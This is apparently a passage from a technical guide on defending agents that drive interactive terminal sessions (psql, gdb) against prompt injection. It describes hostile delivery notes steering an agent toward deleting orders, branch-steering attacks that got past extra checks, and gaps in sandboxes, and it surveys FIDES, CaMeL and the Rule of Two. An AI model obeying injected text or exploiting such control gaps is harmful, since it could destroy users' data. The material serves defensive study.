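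Ctrl-C doesn't reliably end a session. Even if the harness forces the first process to stop, other processes that the first one started may keep running. Bubblewrap's `--die-with-parent` option is supposed to kill the sandboxed processes when the program that launched bubblewrap dies, but a user reported in bubblewrap's issue tracker that it misses some of them unless the sandbox also has its own process namespace. Linux kills every process in such a namespace when the namespace's first process ends. Shutting down a virtual machine also ends every process inside it.

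These controls don't stop work already running on another machine. If the harness kills a local SSH client, a command on the remote server may continue. If it kills psql in the middle of a long deletion, PostgreSQL may not detect the lost connection until the statement has finished, and the deletion is then permanent unless it ran inside an open transaction. To stop the deletion immediately, the harness or an administrator has to cancel the statement on the server.

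Files also remain after the session ends. NVIDIA warns that a long-lived sandbox can accumulate passwords, private code and downloaded programs that a later attacker could use. It recommends creating a new sandbox for each task or replacing the sandbox regularly, such as once a week.

### Recording what happened

After an incident, a list of processes would show that psql ran but not what the agent typed into it. A useful log would record the exact input of each write call, including control keys, along with the program's output, the time, the foreground process and any approval. The harness should keep the log outside the sandbox, where the session can't change it.

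Codex can export a record of its activity, but the export is off by default. Exported events include approval decisions and tool results, with only a snippet of the output. OpenAI turned the export on for its own staff because ordinary security logs can show that a file changed but not what the user asked for. In the shop, a full record would show whether the developer requested a deletion or the agent first mentioned it after reading the delivery notes.

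Detailed logs also create risks. They can contain customers' addresses, and a log of typed input can contain passwords. If a person enters a password through a separate path, the harness should record that she entered it but not the text itself. OpenAI has an AI agent examine its logs when a security alert arrives. The logs contain the same untrusted text that the original agent read, so an instruction in a delivery note could reach the second agent.

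### The controls on session 7

| Control | What it prevents | What it leaves possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only database role | changes to the orders through this connection | reading every row the role can read |
| Sandbox with writes only in the project folder | changes to the developer's other files, even from a shell opened in psql | damage to the project, and scripts that run later |
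| Network access only to the database | sending data to other servers | a new connection to the same database under another role |
| Separate account that can't read the owner's password | that new connection as the owner | use of any secret the account can still read |
| Short-lived database login | reuse of a stolen password after it expires | anything the role permits, over a connection that is already open |
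| Time limit, with all local processes killed | use of the session after the work is done | harm before the limit, and statements still running on the server |
| Log stored outside the sandbox | nothing directly | all of the above, but with a record that helps with repairs |

Some of these controls depend on each other. If a shell opened from psql can read the owner's password, it can log in to the shop's database as the owner even with the rest of the network blocked. The developer has to hide the password as well as limit network destinations.

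With all the controls in place, a hostile delivery note could still affect the agent's answer. The agent might report that old orders are causing the failures and recommend deleting them. The developer could then approve the deletion through the broker, which would run it with the owner's rights.

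## Keeping untrusted text away from the decision to type

The sandbox and the read-only role limit what a line of input can do, but a delivery note can still influence which line the agent types. A developer can reduce that influence by replacing free-form input with tools that accept only a few kinds of request. She can also split the agent so that one model reads the notes and another chooses the input. Both approaches make the agent less useful.

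### Narrower tools

Many jobs that seem to need an open session can use a tool with fewer possible inputs.

| Tool | What the model chooses | What the agent can no longer do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A command with non-interactive options | whether to run it | answer a question that nobody foresaw |
| A parameterised query | one of several prepared queries, and the values for it | explore unfamiliar tables |
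| A debugger interface with named operations | an operation such as "step", and a line number or variable name | evaluate expressions or call functions |
| A menu of answers to known program prompts | one of the listed answers | respond to a new or reworded prompt |

These tools restrict the model only as much as the harness enforces. Non-interactive options help if the harness adds them to a fixed command, but a model that writes the whole command line can still give psql any SQL statement to run. The debugger interface has to check that a "variable name" is only a name, because gdb would otherwise evaluate it as an expression. The menu has to check which program printed a question as well as its wording, since any process can print a copy of an installer's question.

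A hostile note can still affect which option the model picks, so the developer has to be willing to accept the worst option. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe a stricter version called the action-selector pattern. The model translates the user's request into a predefined action and never sees the result, so text in the result can't influence it. They considered this pattern for an assistant that finds and organises files, and concluded that it would lose most of the benefit of using a language model. Under this pattern, the shop's agent could show the developer today's failed orders, but she would have to work out the cause herself.

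### Planning apart from reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a general principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The action selector is one of their six patterns for achieving this. The others are:

- **Plan-then-execute:** the model fixes a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. The text can change the values that pass between the calls but can't add a call.
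- **Map-reduce:** a separate model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no. Ordinary code or another model then combines the answers.
- **Dual LLM:** a privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by name without seeing them.
- **Code-then-execute:** the privileged model writes a complete program in advance, including any calls to quarantined models.
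- **Context minimisation:** the harness removes text that the model no longer needs, such as a customer's request after the model has turned it into a database query.

Fixing the commands in advance may not be enough. Even if the file assistant's plan allowed only a search command and a move command, a hostile file could still direct sensitive documents to a public network drive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyse ten such cases on paper and don't measure success rates.

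CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, implements code-then-execute. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, the privileged model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks these records and allows or denies the call.

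### How FIDES refuses a call

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, a Microsoft system. The planning model in FIDES produces one action at a time, whereas CaMeL writes the whole program first.

FIDES attaches two labels to each value. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When two values are combined, the result is trusted only if both values are, and only people on both lists may read it. For example, if Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

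Suppose the shop used FIDES with three tools, which fetch failed orders, message staff and cancel an order.

1. The developer asks why orders are failing. Her message is trusted, so the planning model's context (all the text it has been given) starts out as trusted.
2. The planning model requests today's failed orders. The harness checks the call against its policy and runs it.
3. The tool labels the order numbers and times as trusted and the delivery notes as untrusted. FIDES stores each note in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, so the context stays trusted.
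4. The planning model asks whether a note contains unusual characters. A quarantined model with no tools reads the note and answers. FIDES stores the answer in another variable, which is also untrusted.
5. The planning model can pass that answer to a tool by name without reading it. If it opens the variable to read the answer, its whole context becomes untrusted.
6. If the planning model then tries to cancel an order, the harness refuses, because the policy allows consequential actions only from a trusted context. Before sending a message, the harness also checks that every recipient may read the contents.

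FIDES labels the choice of tool separately from the values passed to the tool. A policy can therefore allow an untrusted summary in a message as long as the planning model chose the recipient in a trusted context. Allowing untrusted text in a write call would be dangerous, because psql or a shell might run it as a command. A policy for write calls would also have to require that the text is trusted.

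The planning model can also restrict the answer in step 4 to yes or no. A hostile note then controls only one bit, and a policy could let the planning model read the answer and still act. Costa and colleagues designed this feature but left it out of the version they tested.

#### Security and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent with no policies, after the team removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. No attacks succeeded against FIDES with its policies on, but 21 succeeded with them off, because nothing stopped the planning model from opening untrusted variables and then acting.

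The cost appears in the share of tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. But most developers now run agents without such policies. Compared with those agents, FIDES lowers the average completion rate with GPT-4o from about 84% to 50%.

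The perfect security result also depends on correct labels. The team marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so none of those attacks could come through a field wrongly labelled as trusted. A developer of a real system doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and might label the payment system's error messages as trusted without realising that they repeat what the customer typed.

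#### Who writes the policy?

Later papers mostly question the policies and plans that these systems rely on. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the guarantees of CaMeL and FIDES depend on specifications that someone has set beforehand, and asks where those specifications come from. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) objects that a policy on what an agent may release has to be written for each task and doesn't describe what a prompt injection adds. Garby and colleagues (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, criticise building the dual-model pattern into a system as rigid. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) focuses more on the language the plan is written in, because some features of Python make a program hard to analyse before it runs.

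Deciding who writes the policy is especially hard for write calls. In AgentDojo, a developer can classify sending money as consequential and reading a calendar as harmless. But write_stdin can send either a harmless query or a deletion, so a policy based on the tool's name has to allow both or refuse both.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that doesn't need labels on every value. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

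- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should have a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta uses "session" to mean the life of one context window (the text that a model works from), not an open process such as session 7.

With the owner's account, the shop's agent has all three properties. The developer could remove any one of them:

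| Property removed | Change at the shop | What the agent loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | queries leave out delivery notes and any other text from outsiders | faults caused by something in a note |
| B | the agent works on a test database with invented customers | faults that appear only in the real orders |
| C | the agent gets a read-only role and a sandbox with no other network access | the ability to repair what it finds |

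Removing C is probably the best choice here, since the agent can find the cause without changing anything.

The agent could also start with write access and lose it later. Meta allows an agent to change from one pair of properties to another if the change breaks the attack path. In its example, an agent browses the internet first, then loses outside communication when it opens internal systems. At the shop, the harness could close the owner's connection before the agent reads any customer text and switch to a read-only one. It should switch before the first query on the orders table, because it's hard to predict which free-form queries will return a delivery note.

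Starting a fresh context window doesn't reset an open process. If a note led the agent to redefine a command in a shell, the change would still apply when a new context connected to the same shell. The harness has to restart the process as well. It also shouldn't pass the old context's summary to the new context, because the summary could repeat the note's instructions.

Meta cautions that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers, and that a design that follows the rule can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

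### A plan written before the notes arrive

If the agent has to repair the database in the same task, the input it sends can come from a plan that it wrote before reading any customer text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a similar design for a database agent. The model writes the queries and the code that analyses the results, but no model reads the results. The agent therefore can't judge whether the results answer the question, so it can't try another query if they don't.

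The shop's planning model could use the developer's request and the structure of the tables to write this plan:

1. Count today's failed orders by error code.
2. Compare the longest payment code with the length that its column allows.
3. If the code is too long, send the broker a prepared statement that lengthens the column.
4. Otherwise, stop and show the developer the counts.

A delivery note can't cause a deletion, because no step in the plan deletes anything. Someone who could alter the payment codes could at most trigger the change to the column, and the broker would show the developer that change first. But the plan succeeds only because the model guessed the right cause. If an apostrophe in a note had broken the payment step, the plan would have ended at step 4 and the developer would have needed a new plan.

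### Can debugging be separated?

Debugging is harder to plan because a bug can have so many causes. In the gdb example, the agent chose which variable to print after seeing where the program had stopped. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls would solve it whatever the data. Debugging is not data-independent, and neither is most work that needs a session instead of a script.

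The argument that such work can't be fully separated has four premises:

1. The right next input depends on the program's last output.
2. That output can contain text from an outsider, for instance if the program crashes while reading a customer's file.
3. Whatever chooses the next input must therefore use information that an outsider may have shaped.
4. If it can choose any input, the outsider may be able to make it choose a harmful one.

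The argument rules out complete separation, because an outsider who can change the output can have some effect on what the agent does next. But the agent doesn't have to receive the output as free text or be able to send whatever input it chooses, and researchers have tried several ways of limiting one or the other.

None of their experiments used write calls to a terminal program. AgentDojo's tools are separate calls with fixed meanings, and the coding experiments below start a new process for each command. The closest evidence comes from agents that operate desktop programs, which stay open between clicks.

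#### Planning for every likely output

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that click and type on a screen. Before seeing the screen, the planning model writes a program with a branch for each anticipated situation. A quarantined model then looks at the screen and answers questions such as whether the login page is open, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. On average, the plans had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches in AgentDojo. About half of each plan never ran.

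The team tested the system on 109 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen. The system completed 28.4% at the first attempt and 56.9% if any of five attempts counted as a success. The paper's claim that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance rests on the second figure. That figure is a poor guide to performance on a live database, where the agent can't undo a bad attempt and start again.

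The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A FIDES version used 29.6 times as many, because it resent the whole history to the planning model at every step.

An outsider can't add an action to the plan but can influence which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. The team tested two extra checks, one that compared the screen with the page's code and one that used other models for a second opinion, but some versions of the attack got past both. Similarly, a program running in a debugger could print a fake "Breakpoint" message to make the plan take the wrong branch.

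Foerster and colleagues left out the policies that CaMeL and FIDES normally apply to values, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. The effect of typing "yes" into a session likewise depends on the prompt it answers, so their results are probably a better guide to write calls than AgentDojo's.

#### Answers without free text

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, allowed the quarantined model to report what it had found, but only as numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from fixed lists. They tried this on a coding agent that repairs bugs from public reports:

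1. A quarantined agent reads the report and explores a copy of the code. It returns a bug category from a fixed list, along with the file numbers and line numbers of suspicious code.
2. A planning agent that never sees the report uses these to write three possible repair plans.
3. A quarantined judge compares the plans with the report and returns only the number of the best one.
4. A privileged agent carries out that plan on a fresh copy of the code.

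The team tested the design with GPT-5.2 on 180 real bugs. Attacks in the bug reports succeeded 98.9% of the time against the ordinary agent and never against the separated one. However, the share of bugs repaired fell from 68.3% to 45.0%, because the separated agent loses the reports' written explanations. The same method did not reduce performance in a shopping task and a calendar task, where a score or a time slot contains nearly all that the agent needs to know.

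Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile bug report can still point the agent to the wrong lines, and that designing a good set of answers took considerable testing. They placed attacks only in the bug report, but in a debugging session the program may keep printing outsiders' text while the privileged agent works, so the harness would have to restrict that output too.

Restricted answers limit how much an outsider can convey, but what the answers control matters more than the amount. A choice among eight debugger operations carries three bits, so 20 choices carry 60. If all eight operations only inspect the program, an attacker who chooses the whole sequence can do little harm. But a single yes-or-no answer can cause a disaster if "yes" leads to deleting the orders table.

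#### A fresh session with fewer rights

Another option is to let an agent read the output freely but give it few rights. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) introduces CapScope, an addition to the coding agent Pi. Before the agent reads any file or output, a separate model call uses the developer's request and the list of file names to predict which files and commands the task will need. The harness limits the task to those files and commands, then gives each sub-agent access to only some of them. The sub-agent that runs the tests can't edit the source code, so a hostile test result can't get it to insert a back door.

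The team ran five repair tasks with malicious text in five kinds of places. The injected action took place in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope and in 33 to 47 of 75 under three less restrictive schemes. CapScope completed 68 repairs, and the others completed 68 to 72. The loss of usefulness was much smaller than in the bug-report experiment, perhaps because each sub-agent could still read ordinary text.

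CapScope checks the command that starts a program, so permission to start a debugger would presumably cover anything the agent later typed into it. A permitted test command can also run hostile code from the project, so Bouras and colleagues say a sandbox is still necessary. They didn't test hostile file names, which the model reads before the harness sets the permissions.

#### Combining them for the debugger

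A developer could combine restricted answers with reduced rights. One agent would run gdb in a sandbox with no network access, on a copy of the program and the file that crashes it. It could read all the output and type anything, because the sandbox would contain nothing valuable. It would return only a file number, a line number and a category of bug. A second agent, with permission to edit the real code, would receive those answers and never see the debugger's output.

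The second agent would still need feedback on whether its repair worked. The harness could run the test and return only "pass" or "fail", since the full test output might repeat text from the customer's file. The agent might then need several attempts to fix a bug that it could have fixed sooner with the full output.
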